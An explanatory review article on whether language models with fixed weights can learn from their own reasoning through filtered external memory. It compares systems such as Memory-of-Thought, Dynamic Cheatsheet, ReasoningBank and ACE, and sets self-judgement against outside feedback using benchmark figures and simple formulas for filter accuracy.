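# Can a language model learn from its own reasoning through a filtered external memory?

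## How a language model stores and reuses its own reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any given passage, and developers normally don't change them after training ends. The model computes each answer from its weights and its context, which is the text it reads when it produces the answer, such as instructions, a question, and perhaps some documents. Answering doesn't change the weights, so when the software discards the context, the model's reasoning is lost too. The next time someone poses the same problem, the model starts from the same place.

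Researchers call this property statelessness. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says it causes models to repeat reasoning errors from task to task. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant on a large software project. Every Monday, the assistant works out the directory layout again and retries the fix that broke the program on Friday.

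Retraining a model on its own experience is expensive, and customers who reach the model only through a company's interface usually cannot do it. A less expensive alternative is to have the model write down what it worked out, store that text outside the model in an external memory, and place it in the context on later tasks. This changes the model's input but not its weights. Some of the notes will be wrong, so the system also needs a filter, meaning whatever decides which notes it stores, keeps, shows to the model or deletes. Researchers disagree over whether the model can filter the notes alone, whether information about correctness has to come from outside, and whether a frozen model that reads its own notes is learning at all.

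### The memory loop

Systems differ in detail, but most repeat the same cycle. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives a compact notation for it.

The cycle begins when the model attempts a task, *x*. The model usually works as an agent, meaning that software passes its output to tools, websites or a game and returns the results, over many turns. The raw record of the attempt, with its actions, results and reasoning, is an episode, *e*. The model, a test program or a person then judges the attempt and attaches a verdict, *y*, such as success or failure.

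The system then writes the task, the episode and the verdict to an episode store, *M*. In many systems, the model also reads one or more episodes and writes lessons, which are rules, strategies or warnings for later tasks. These lessons go into a lesson store, *S*. A playbook is a collection of lessons that the system gives to the model.

The stores then need maintenance. Du stresses that a well-designed system merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as adding new ones. If *A* stands for the newly written lessons and *U* for the maintenance rule, the lesson store becomes *U*(*S*, *A*). One form of maintenance is consolidation, in which the model rewrites or merges stored material into more general lessons, but this can make the model perform worse. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that curated its own memory and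 rewrote it in full at every step. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model scored 66.7. After the next rewrite the memory held 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 that the model scored with no memory.

Before the next task, a retrieval rule, *R*, selects material from both stores, up to some length limit, to form the retrieved context, *C* = *R*(*x*, *M* ∪ *S*). Most systems look for stored text that resembles the new task, but Du points out that resemblance is an imperfect guide to usefulness. For example, a user who types "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question. Other systems skip the selection and give the model the whole playbook.

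The next attempt then follows from the task and the retrieved context:

*e* ~ π( · | *x*, *C* )

Here π is the model with its fixed weights, and the line means that the model draws a new episode from the probabilities it assigns to possible attempts, given *x* and *C*. Since π never changes, stored experience can affect later work only through *C*. The new episode then goes into *M* and the cycle repeats. Each attempt therefore depends partly on earlier ones, and Du warns that one bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps.

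The filter can act at any point after the first attempt. It can keep an episode out of *M*, remove a lesson through *U*, or leave a lesson in the store and never retrieve it. To measure whether the memory helps, *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines *V*(*S*) as the model's average success when it receives the lessons in *S*, and *V*(∅) as its average success when it receives none, which is the no-memory baseline. A playbook helps only if *V*(*S*) > *V*(∅), and even one that looks impressive can fail to meet this condition.

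*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of the loop. Its agent retried a single task several times, writing a short criticism of itself after each failure and reading the last one to three criticisms before trying again. The agent received feedback on every attempt before it wrote any criticism. On encyclopedia questions, the feedback came from a comparison with the reference answer; on household tasks in a text game, from a hand-written rule or a language model's verdict; and on programming problems, from tests the model had written itself.

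### Episodes and lessons

An episode records what happened. Wang and colleagues note that recording actions or explanations does not show that they were correct. A lesson generalizes from an episode, so its writer has to decide which details mattered and when the pattern will hold again. In Du's example, a user corrected the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Each correction is an episode. The lesson drawn from them, "The user prefers day before month", could be false if, for instance, all three documents were for a British client.

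Luo and colleagues divide the same process into three stages. Storage keeps the raw record, reflection corrects or criticises a single record, and what they call experience compresses many similar records into much shorter rules. The practical reason to write lessons is that they are shorter. Long contexts take more compute to process, and models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

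Compressing experience into a summary can also discard details the model needs. *S3Gym* (2026), a benchmark built on seven text-based games, compares summaries with raw history. Models practise on an easier version of each game and then play a stricter one, with either the raw history of their practice or their own summary of it in the context. They judge their own moves throughout, because the benchmark withholds the true scores. One measure adds up how far, and for how long, a model stays above its starting score. For GPT-5.5, replacing raw history with a summary raised that figure from 0.47 to 16.8 on the chess task but cut it from 548 to 33 on a plant-defence game. The games use different scales, so only the direction of the change is comparable. *S3Gym* concludes that summaries help where a few strategic rules capture the experience, but often do worse than raw history where success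 depends on exact details of the situation.

### A correct lesson and a wrong one

A hypothetical agent books deliveries for a warehouse in Berlin. A customer in Lisbon wants the goods at 15:00. *M* and *S* are empty, so *C* is too. Partway through the task, the agent opens the booking tool's help page, which gives all times in Berlin time. Lisbon is an hour behind Berlin, so the agent enters 16:00, and the tool returns "booking accepted". The model correctly judges its attempt a success, and the episode goes into *M*.

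Suppose the model now writes this lesson: "The booking tool runs on Berlin time, so convert the customer's local time first." The next customer is in Helsinki, an hour ahead of Berlin, and wants a delivery at 10:00. Retrieval matches this booking to the earlier one and places the lesson in *C*. The agent converts 10:00 to 09:00 without opening the help page, and the van arrives on time.

Suppose that, after the same successful episode, the model instead stores in *S* the sentence "add one hour to the customer's time before booking." This accurately describes the Lisbon delivery, but when the agent applies it to Helsinki, it enters 11:00 and the van arrives at noon local time, two hours late. With an empty memory, the agent might well have taken the slower route of opening the help page again and booked the right slot.

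The tool returns "booking accepted" for 11:00 just as it does for 09:00. A model that judges from that message will record a second success, making the bad lesson look better supported. A program that compared the arrival time with the customer's request would record a failure. Deleting the lesson would leave the Helsinki episode in *M*, so the model could derive the same rule again, which Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

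Real playbooks contain lessons of this kind. On AppWorld, Pham and colleagues found a lesson that told the agent to always give a concrete answer when it closes a task. This sounds careful, but many of the tasks expect no answer.

### Who judges

In the delivery example everything turned on where the verdict came from. The possible sources run from those that add nothing from outside the model to those that add a great deal:

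| Source of judgement | What it adds from outside the model |
|---|---|
| Self-judgement | No correctness information. The model, or a copy of it, reviews the attempt without an answer key. |
| Agreement among the model's own samples | No correctness information. The model answers several times and the filter keeps the most common answer. |
| Outcome signal | Often a single fact about each attempt: a test result, a game score, a proof checker's verdict. |
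| Stronger model | Criticism and corrections from a system with other weights, which may themselves be wrong. |
| Answer key | The correct answer to each task. |
| People | Correct answers, reasons for them, and decisions about what should count as success. |

The boundaries are loose in places. An outcome signal can be one bit or a detailed report, and Pham and colleagues tested a memory system once with only a pass or fail and once with the result of every individual test. Published classifications divide the field similarly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), for instance, separates feedback that people steer from feedback grounded in an environment, and classifies execution results, tests and rule-based checks as verifiable feedback.

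Language models judge their own moves more accurately in some games than in others. In *S3Gym*, across more than 116,000 moves, the models' judgements of whether a move had earned a positive score matched the hidden scorer about 88% of the time in the plant-defence game and about 50% of the time in chess, which is no better than a coin flip. Even the high figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, since many moves earn nothing and a model can often be right by guessing "no score".

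*MoT* (Li and Qiu, 2023) used agreement among samples to choose which reasoning to store. Agreement can filter out random errors, but not an error that the model makes every time. The clearest figures on this come from training models on questions they generate themselves, where answers must also be judged without an answer key. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a study of video questions, used a program to compute the true answers and had a model answer each question eight times. The most common answer was wrong for 56.8% of the questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Even a filter that required all eight answers to agree would have kept a wrong answer for 21.3% of the questions with the smaller model.

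Very little outside information can make a filter's verdicts more accurate, and more of it does not guarantee greater accuracy. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), human raters checked answers to 500 generated questions about images. Majority voting had accepted wrong answers in 24% of cases, a model acting as judge in 18%, and the paper's own method in 6%. In that method, the model writes a structured description of the image and checks the individual facts in it, then fixed, hand-written programs compute each answer from the description. People supplied only the programs, not an answer key. The method kept 76% of the questions, compared with 92% for majority voting. The resulting labels were used to train weights, not stored in a memory, but the error rates are relevant to any filter that relies on the same kinds of judge.

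### Two meanings of "without a supervisor"

An outside supervisor, in the broad sense, is any person, answer key, stronger model or outcome signal that supplies correctness information the model did not produce. Researchers who call a system unsupervised often mean only that no person takes part. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes the two ideas. It calls a learning loop autonomous if people do not intervene after it starts, and self-evolving if, in addition, the agent itself chooses the goals, provides the feedback or makes the updates, or does more than one of these. A loop can meet both conditions even if a simulator decides which attempts succeeded.

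Zhang and colleagues report that their system, ACE, improves "without labeled supervision". On AppWorld, it raised the average score from 42.4 to 57.2 without an answer key, close to the 59.4 it reached with one. The same model filled every role in ACE, so the knowledge did not come from a stronger model. But the agent writes code in AppWorld, and the part of ACE that writes lessons receives the result of running that code, so ACE improved without human feedback but with an outcome signal throughout.

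Results on two finance benchmarks were less consistent. ACE updated its playbook after each question, again with no answer key. Its accuracy at labeling items in company filings fell from 70.7 to 67.3, whereas with the answer key it rose to 76.7. Its accuracy on financial calculations rose from 67.5 to 78.5 even without the key. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model curates its own notes, became less accurate on both benchmarks when it had no key. Zhang and colleagues conclude that without correct answers or reliable execution results, misleading material can pollute the context. ACE's gain on the calculation benchmark shows that this does not always happen.

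*S3Gym* is closer to the strict meaning of learning from one's own reasoning, since the agent receives no human feedback or scores while it practises. It still sees what happens on the board after each move, which in some games reveals a good deal about whether the move was sound. Scores rose for some combinations of model and game and stayed flat for others.

A reader can't tell from a system's name which meaning applies. ReasoningBank is designed to store strategies that the model draws from attempts it has judged itself. But when *Hippo* (2026) compared memory systems on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, ReasoningBank also received the official outcomes and reference answers while it built its memory.

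## The case that a model can filter its own memory

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Finding one for 7, 7, 8 and 11 takes some trial and error, but checking that 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) works takes only basic arithmetic. If a model checks finished attempts more accurately than it produces them, its verdicts contain information that a single attempt lacks, and an external memory can make that information available in later tasks.

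*Mind the Gap* (2024) gives this idea a formal definition. A generator *f* produces answers, and a verifier *g* scores them. Let *J*(*f*) be the average success of the generator's answers, and *J*(*f*, *g*) their average success once the answers with better scores count for more. The generation-verification gap is the difference:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*, *g*) − *J*(*f*)

When one model fills both roles, a positive gap means its own verdicts can improve its results. But the verifier has nothing to choose between if the model gives the same answer every time. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most 0.01, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

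The gap is not positive everywhere. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even the most powerful models often cannot reliably verify their own outputs, and that training a model to answer better does not make it equally better at judging answers. But the case for self-filtering does not require a reliable judge, because its supporters also hold that failed attempts contain useful lessons, and that a model that reads both good and bad lessons gains more from the good ones than it loses to the bad. Zhang and colleagues, who built ACE, argue that models work best with long, detailed playbooks and can pick out the relevant parts unaided. In the Google blog post *ReasoningBank*, Yan and Lee (2026) say their system lets an agent keep learning from its successes and failures after deployment.

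The experiments behind these claims used models that newer ones now outperform, so their absolute scores are outdated. The useful comparison is between the same model with and without a memory.

### Storing the answers that samples agree on

An early version of the approach, Memory-of-Thought, dates from 2023. Li and Qiu gave a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT a set of questions without answers and had it work through them before the test began. The model sampled several lines of reasoning for each question. The system kept the most common answer, together with one line of reasoning that led to it, and measured how much the samples disagreed:

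*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that gave answer *a*. If all eight samples agree, *u* is 0. If five give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, *u* is about 0.90. The filter discarded every question whose *u* exceeded a threshold.

During the test, the system sorted the stored questions into four clusters. In each cluster it found the ten questions most similar to the new one, and the model chose the most helpful of the ten. The system then added the four chosen questions to the context, with their reasoning and answers.

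With a memory filtered by agreement among its samples, the model averaged 69.2 over ten benchmarks, against 65.5 with a fixed set of worked examples. When Li and Qiu used an answer key to remove the wrong memories instead, the average was 71.3. Filtering by agreement therefore achieved 3.7 of the 5.8 points gained with the answer key. With no filter, the model did slightly worse on some benchmarks than with the fixed examples, so the filtering contributed to the gain.

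Retrieval mattered at least as much. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, four memories chosen at random gave a score of 57.5, about the same as the 57.6 from the fixed examples. Memories that the model selected for each question raised the score to 65.7.

The method also helped without the human-written worked examples that the model had imitated. When the model had only an instruction to think step by step, adding the memory raised its score on one commonsense benchmark from 69.2 to 81.5.

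Unlike later systems, Memory-of-Thought completes its memory before the test starts, so a wrong memory can lead to a wrong answer but cannot affect later memories.

### A cheatsheet the model rewrites

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had the model update its notes as it went. The system alternates between two steps:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

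In the first step, the model reads question *x*ᵢ and the current notes *M*ᵢ and writes an answer, *y*ᵢ. In the second step, the same model acts as curator and rewrites the notes. Its instructions are to keep solutions that are correct or widely useful, to correct or remove entries that have proved wrong or been replaced by a better method, and to keep the notes short. Another version of the method retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, with the model's answers to them, and updates the notes before the model answers.

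The curator has no answer key, so it has to judge the solutions itself. It gets some outside help from a Python interpreter, which runs any code the model writes and returns the result. Whether that result amounts to an outcome signal depends on the task. In the Game of 24, a program can determine whether an answer is right by computing whether the expression equals 24. On a competition geometry problem, the interpreter can confirm a calculation but not the reasoning that led to it.

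Suzgun and colleagues ran several comparisons that separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the rest of the setup. One gave the model the same detailed instructions and interpreter but an empty cheatsheet. Another pasted similar past answers into the context unedited. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Minimal prompt | Full instructions, empty memory | Unedited past answers | Cheatsheet | Cheatsheet with retrieval |
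|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation balancing, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Equation balancing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
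| AIME 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

GPT-4o's rise from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24 comes almost entirely from one program. Early in the run of 100 puzzles, the model wrote a Python script that tries arrangements of the numbers and operations until one gives 24. The curator stored the script, and the model ran roughly the same one on later puzzles. The instructions and the interpreter account for 9 points of the rise, and the memory accounts for the other 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same tools but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, never stored a general method, and rose from 12% to 14%. The result shows how much a single good entry can help when every task has the same form and the computer can check the answer. It is weak evidence about whether a model can recognize a good lesson when nothing checks the answer.

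The AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, is a harder test of that. On the 30 questions of the 2024 exam, Claude's correct answers rose from 7 to 15 (23.3% to 50.0%). With full instructions and an empty memory it got 11, so the cheatsheet added 4. With unedited past answers it got 13, so curation itself added 2. On 133 questions from 2020 to 2024, Claude scored 39.1% with unedited answers and 40.6% with the better cheatsheet, again a difference of 2 questions. Curation did more on the 2025 exam (11 correct answers against 7), though on 30 questions that difference could easily be luck.

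Claude's earlier answers to AIME questions helped it even though nobody had removed the wrong ones, as one would expect if good material outweighs bad. These figures are much weaker evidence that Claude's own filtering improved its results.

Some models scored lower with the notes. GPT-4o scored 53.2% on engineering questions with a minimal prompt and 44.0% with the first version of the cheatsheet. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 with the retrieval version. Suzgun and colleagues argue that a weak model solves too few problems correctly, so its notes fill up with flawed or partial strategies.

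### Turning failures into warnings

Dynamic Cheatsheet gains most when the model finds a method that works. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also aims to use failed attempts. Its agent receives a stream of tasks and no answer key. After each task, the same model that did the work labels the attempt "success" or "failure", based on the user's request, the record of the attempt, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. The judging instructions are fairly specific. For example, an agent asked for a shop's most-searched items has probably failed if it never sorted the items by number of searches.

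The model receives one of two prompts, depending on the verdict. It either explains why the attempt succeeded or works out why it failed and how to prevent a repeat. In both cases it writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The instructions require lessons that apply beyond the particular website or request.

ReasoningBank adds every item to its store and never removes any. For a new task, it retrieves the items from the most similar earlier task and places them in the context, with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them. The filter therefore consists of the retrieval rule and the agent's choice to follow or ignore a lesson. The agent's self-judgement determines only whether an episode becomes advice or a warning, not whether it is stored.

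In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent for the date of their first purchase in an online shop. Without memory, the agent looks at a table of recent orders and reports the latest date. When its memory includes a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the correct date.

On 684 WebArena tasks, the memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. In these runs only the model judged its attempts, whereas the *Hippo* comparison supplied official outcomes. The agents also worked on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, where they could see the output of the commands they ran but not the results of the tests that scored them. There the memory raised Flash's success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% and Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%.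 The effect was smallest on Mind2Web, a benchmark that tests web agents on unfamiliar sites. Flash chose the right action in 36.6% of steps in domains new to it, up from 31.9%, but completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

Judging and writing lessons for the memory took extra computation, but the agent reached its goals in fewer steps, and the total number of tokens per task rose by only about 4%.

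Ouyang and colleagues tested whether lessons from failures help by running Flash on the 187 shopping tasks. It solved 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Most of the gain came from successes, which added about 14 solved tasks, while failures added about six. How a system uses failures also matters, because a routine copied from a failed attempt is likely to fail again, while a warning about it may help. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that extracts reusable routines from past attempts, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when it drew on failed attempts as well.

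Retrieving extra lessons can do harm. On the same tasks, the agent's score fell from 49.7% with the lessons of one earlier task to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three, and 44.4% with four. All four scores were still higher than the score with an empty memory.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Ouyang and colleagues also checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts on the shopping tasks matched the true outcomes 72.7% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent failed on 50% to 61% of these tasks, depending on whether it had a memory, so a judge that called every attempt a failure would have been right about as often.

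Ouyang and colleagues then replaced the judge with a simulated one whose accuracy they could set. To imitate a judge that is right 90% of the time, they reversed 10% of the true outcomes at random. They tried accuracies from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and a perfect judge gave the best result. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to errors in the judge's verdicts.

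This is some of the most direct evidence for the position, and the system's design makes it plausible. If a verdict is wrong, the model writes the wrong kind of lesson about one episode. The agent sees that lesson only when a similar task comes up, and it can still ignore it.

However, reversing verdicts at random spreads the errors evenly across the tasks. A real judge tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, as the booking agent would with its "booking accepted" message, and its wrong verdicts then all support the same bad rule. Random errors produce some lessons that contradict each other, and correct lessons from similar tasks can outnumber the wrong ones, but a systematic error may leave no correct lessons. The test covers one model on one group of websites, and it measures tolerance only for random errors.

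A model can depend less on a single verdict by comparing several attempts at the same task. Ouyang and colleagues call this memory-aware test-time scaling, where test-time scaling means spending more computation on each task when the model is in use. In the parallel form, the agent attempts the task several times with its retrieved lessons in context. The model then reads all the attempts together, looks for what the better ones share and where the others went wrong, and writes up to five lessons. In the sequential form, the agent makes one attempt and rechecks it repeatedly, and its notes from rechecking become material for lessons.

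Flash solved 55.1% of the shopping tasks when it made five attempts at each and chose the best one itself, compared with 49.7% when it made a single attempt. With five attempts but no memory, it solved 42.2%. When the system drew lessons from each of the five attempts separately instead of comparing them, the score was 52.4%, so the comparison added about five solved tasks out of 187. Rechecking a single attempt did nearly as well as making five, at 54.5%. None of these runs used an answer key, but making five attempts takes far more computation than making one.

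### Keeping lessons as separate entries

A model that rewrites its whole memory can lose most of it, as happened on AppWorld. Suzgun and colleagues noticed a milder form, in which the curator wrote that earlier content was "preserved" but left out the content itself. Zhang and colleagues designed ACE to avoid this by storing the playbook as a list of separate entries.

ACE has three roles, and in the main experiments one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all of them. The generator attempts the task and notes which entries in the playbook helped or misled it. The reflector reads the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong, and tags the entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. The curator reads that diagnosis and proposes only what the playbook lacks. An ordinary program then adds the new entries, updates each old entry's counts of helpful and harmful tags, and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld's normal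 test tasks, the average score was 70.3 with separate entries, 56.9 when Zhang and colleagues made ACE rewrite the playbook instead, and 53.3 with no memory.

The public version of ACE may filter less than this description suggests. *CONTRAMEM* (2026), which adapted the released AppWorld code to compare memory systems, found that the default path only adds entries, without the refining operations that Zhang and colleagues describe. In that version, the quality of the playbook depends on what the reflector and curator initially write.

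The reflector receives different information in different experiments. Its AppWorld prompt has places for a correct reference program and for the results of tests on the agent's work. In the runs without labels, the reflector used the results of running the agent's code. *PREPING* (2026), which reused ACE's prompts, also varied the feedback. The reflector received the benchmark's feedback when ACE learned from practice tasks, but received no substitute for it when ACE learned during the test.

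An example in the reflector's printed prompt shows why the missing information matters. An agent counting a user's playlists reads only a fixed number of pages. Its code runs without error, but the test report shows 10 playlists where there should be 23. A reflector that saw only the result of running the code would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The printed prompts also contain a little knowledge about AppWorld, including the advice to identify a user's roommates through the phone app. If the runs without labels used the same prompts, people had supplied that lesson in advance.

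### The same playbook with and without the answers

Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on several models with and without an answer key, and their results are the clearest evidence of how much the key adds. In the runs below, the system built its playbook from training tasks, going over them up to five times, and then attempted new ones.

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | ACE without answers | ACE with answers |
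|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks only | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| Labeling company filings | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Labeling company filings | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Labeling company filings | GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| Labeling company filings | Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
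| Financial calculations | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Financial calculations | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| Financial calculations | GPT-5.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 84.5 |

The playbook built without answers beats the empty memory in all ten rows. On AppWorld, the answers add almost nothing, and GPT-5.1 did slightly better without them, perhaps by chance. But running code on AppWorld supplies an outcome signal, so the AppWorld rows support only the weaker claim that a model can manage without labels.

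The filings task comes closer to testing the stronger claim, because a model that labels an item in a report gets no feedback from a computer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 0.4 points without the correct answers and 7.6 with them, while GPT-5.1 gained 4.7 without them and 7.5 with them. The results for calculations are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 15.5 points without the answers and 18 with them, but Zhang and colleagues list "formula correctness" among the kinds of feedback that make ACE robust, so the model may have received feedback from the task even when the answers were missing.

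ACE can also learn during the test, answering each question once and then updating the playbook. When it did this without answers on the filings, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost accuracy, but the other three models gained: GPT-OSS-120B rose from 66.6 to 70.5, GPT-5.1 from 73.5 to 75.2, and Llama-3.3-70B from 62.5 to 63.6. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 56.1 this way, or 59.5 if it began with a playbook from the training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, under the same conditions, reached 51.9 on AppWorld. On the filings, all four models scored lower with it than with an empty memory, and GPT-OSS-120B fell by 10.8 points. The effect of self-curation evidently depends on the system, since two systems can move the same model's score in opposite directions when neither has the answers.

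Zhang and colleagues also tested how many bad lessons a playbook can tolerate. At regular intervals while ACE learned to label filings, they replaced the reflector with one instructed to give harmful advice. Accuracy was 78.3 with no harmful reflections, 77.0 when one in ten was harmful, and 76.1 when one in five was. It fell below the 70.7 of an empty memory only when every reflection was harmful, dropping to 66.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 76.6 when a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the reflector.

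ACE reached the 78.3 in this test with the answer key, so the undisturbed reflections drew on correct answers. The experiment shows that a playbook can tolerate bad lessons when most of the others come from a reflector that has the right answer. Without the key, the mix of good and bad lessons is worse from the start, and on this benchmark DeepSeek-V3.1's unaided playbook raised its score by only 0.4 points even with no harmful advice added. Single scores may also overstate or understate a system's performance, since Pham and colleagues describe the growth of ACE's and Dynamic Cheatsheet's playbooks as unstable. Zhang and colleagues accept that ACE needs a reasonably strong reflector, and that the playbook will contain no useful insights if no model can extract them from the task.

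## The case that the filter must bring information from outside the model

A model that wrongly believes a booking tool takes the customer's local time will write that belief into its lessons. If the same model then reviews the lessons, it will probably approve them, because the belief is still in its weights. The argument for outside information is that a reviewer who shares the writer's misconceptions will approve the writer's errors, so a memory filtered only by the model will keep the mistakes the model is most prone to make. Catching them requires information that the model did not produce.

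Self-judgement can still remove some errors on this view. How much it helps depends on how often the judge accepts wrong work.

### How accepted errors add up

Suppose a filter judges 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct. It accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is 54, and 50% of the wrong ones, which is 20. The store then holds 74 entries, and 73% of them are correct. In general, let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the rate at which the filter accepts correct attempts, and *b* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of correct entries in the store is

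*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| Attempts that are correct (*p*) | Correct attempts accepted (*a*) | Wrong attempts accepted (*b*) | Stored entries that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% | 31% |

Dividing the correct entries by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

correct / wrong = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*

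The filter multiplies the odds that an entry is correct by *a*/*b*, so it helps only if *a* is larger than *b*. A filter that accepts 90% of correct and incorrect entries alike doesn't make the store more accurate. The filter is equally good in the first and last rows of the table, but most of what it stores in the last row is wrong because the model got most of the tasks wrong. Self-judgement therefore leaves the most errors on hard tasks, where the model has the most to learn.

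A judge's overall accuracy does not determine what share of the attempts it accepts are correct. ReasoningBank's judge matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. If the agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks, that accuracy fits a judge that accepts 90% of successful attempts (*a* = 0.9) and 39% of failed ones (*b* = 0.39), in which case 61% of accepted attempts are correct. It also fits a stricter judge with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.12, whose accepted attempts are 73% correct.

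The formula counts every entry equally, although one entry can matter far more than the rest, as GPT-4o's Game of 24 program did. It also leaves out the warnings a model can draw from failed attempts.

Majority voting, which Memory-of-Thought used as its filter, has a similar limit. Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time. Five independent samples give a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

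10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

On a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.32. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model scores 50% with or without the vote. Taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority likewise helps on problems where the initial majority is right and hurts where it is wrong.

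### Self-correction without an answer key

Much of the early evidence comes from studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and may replace it. Self-correction, like filtering a memory, requires the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two rounds without an answer key, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

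The results reversed when an answer key stopped the process as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the maths questions and 89.7% on the commonsense questions. The key protected right answers from revision. On a multiple-choice test, it also revealed when the model's last choice was wrong, which left fewer options to guess from. Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported for Reflexion to such labels, and concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

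They also tested a debate in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate answered 83.0% of the maths problems correctly, while a majority vote among nine separate responses answered 88.2% correctly.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey published the following year by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training for it. Some studies had also used a poor prompt for the first attempt, which made it easier for the second to do better.

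Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length, revise their answers with no new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths, and 9 of 26 on causal inference. In most of the other cases it raised accuracy, sometimes by more than 25 points.

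Whether a model gains depends partly on how good it was to begin with. If *q* is its initial accuracy, *R* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *H* the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *q*)*R* − *qH*

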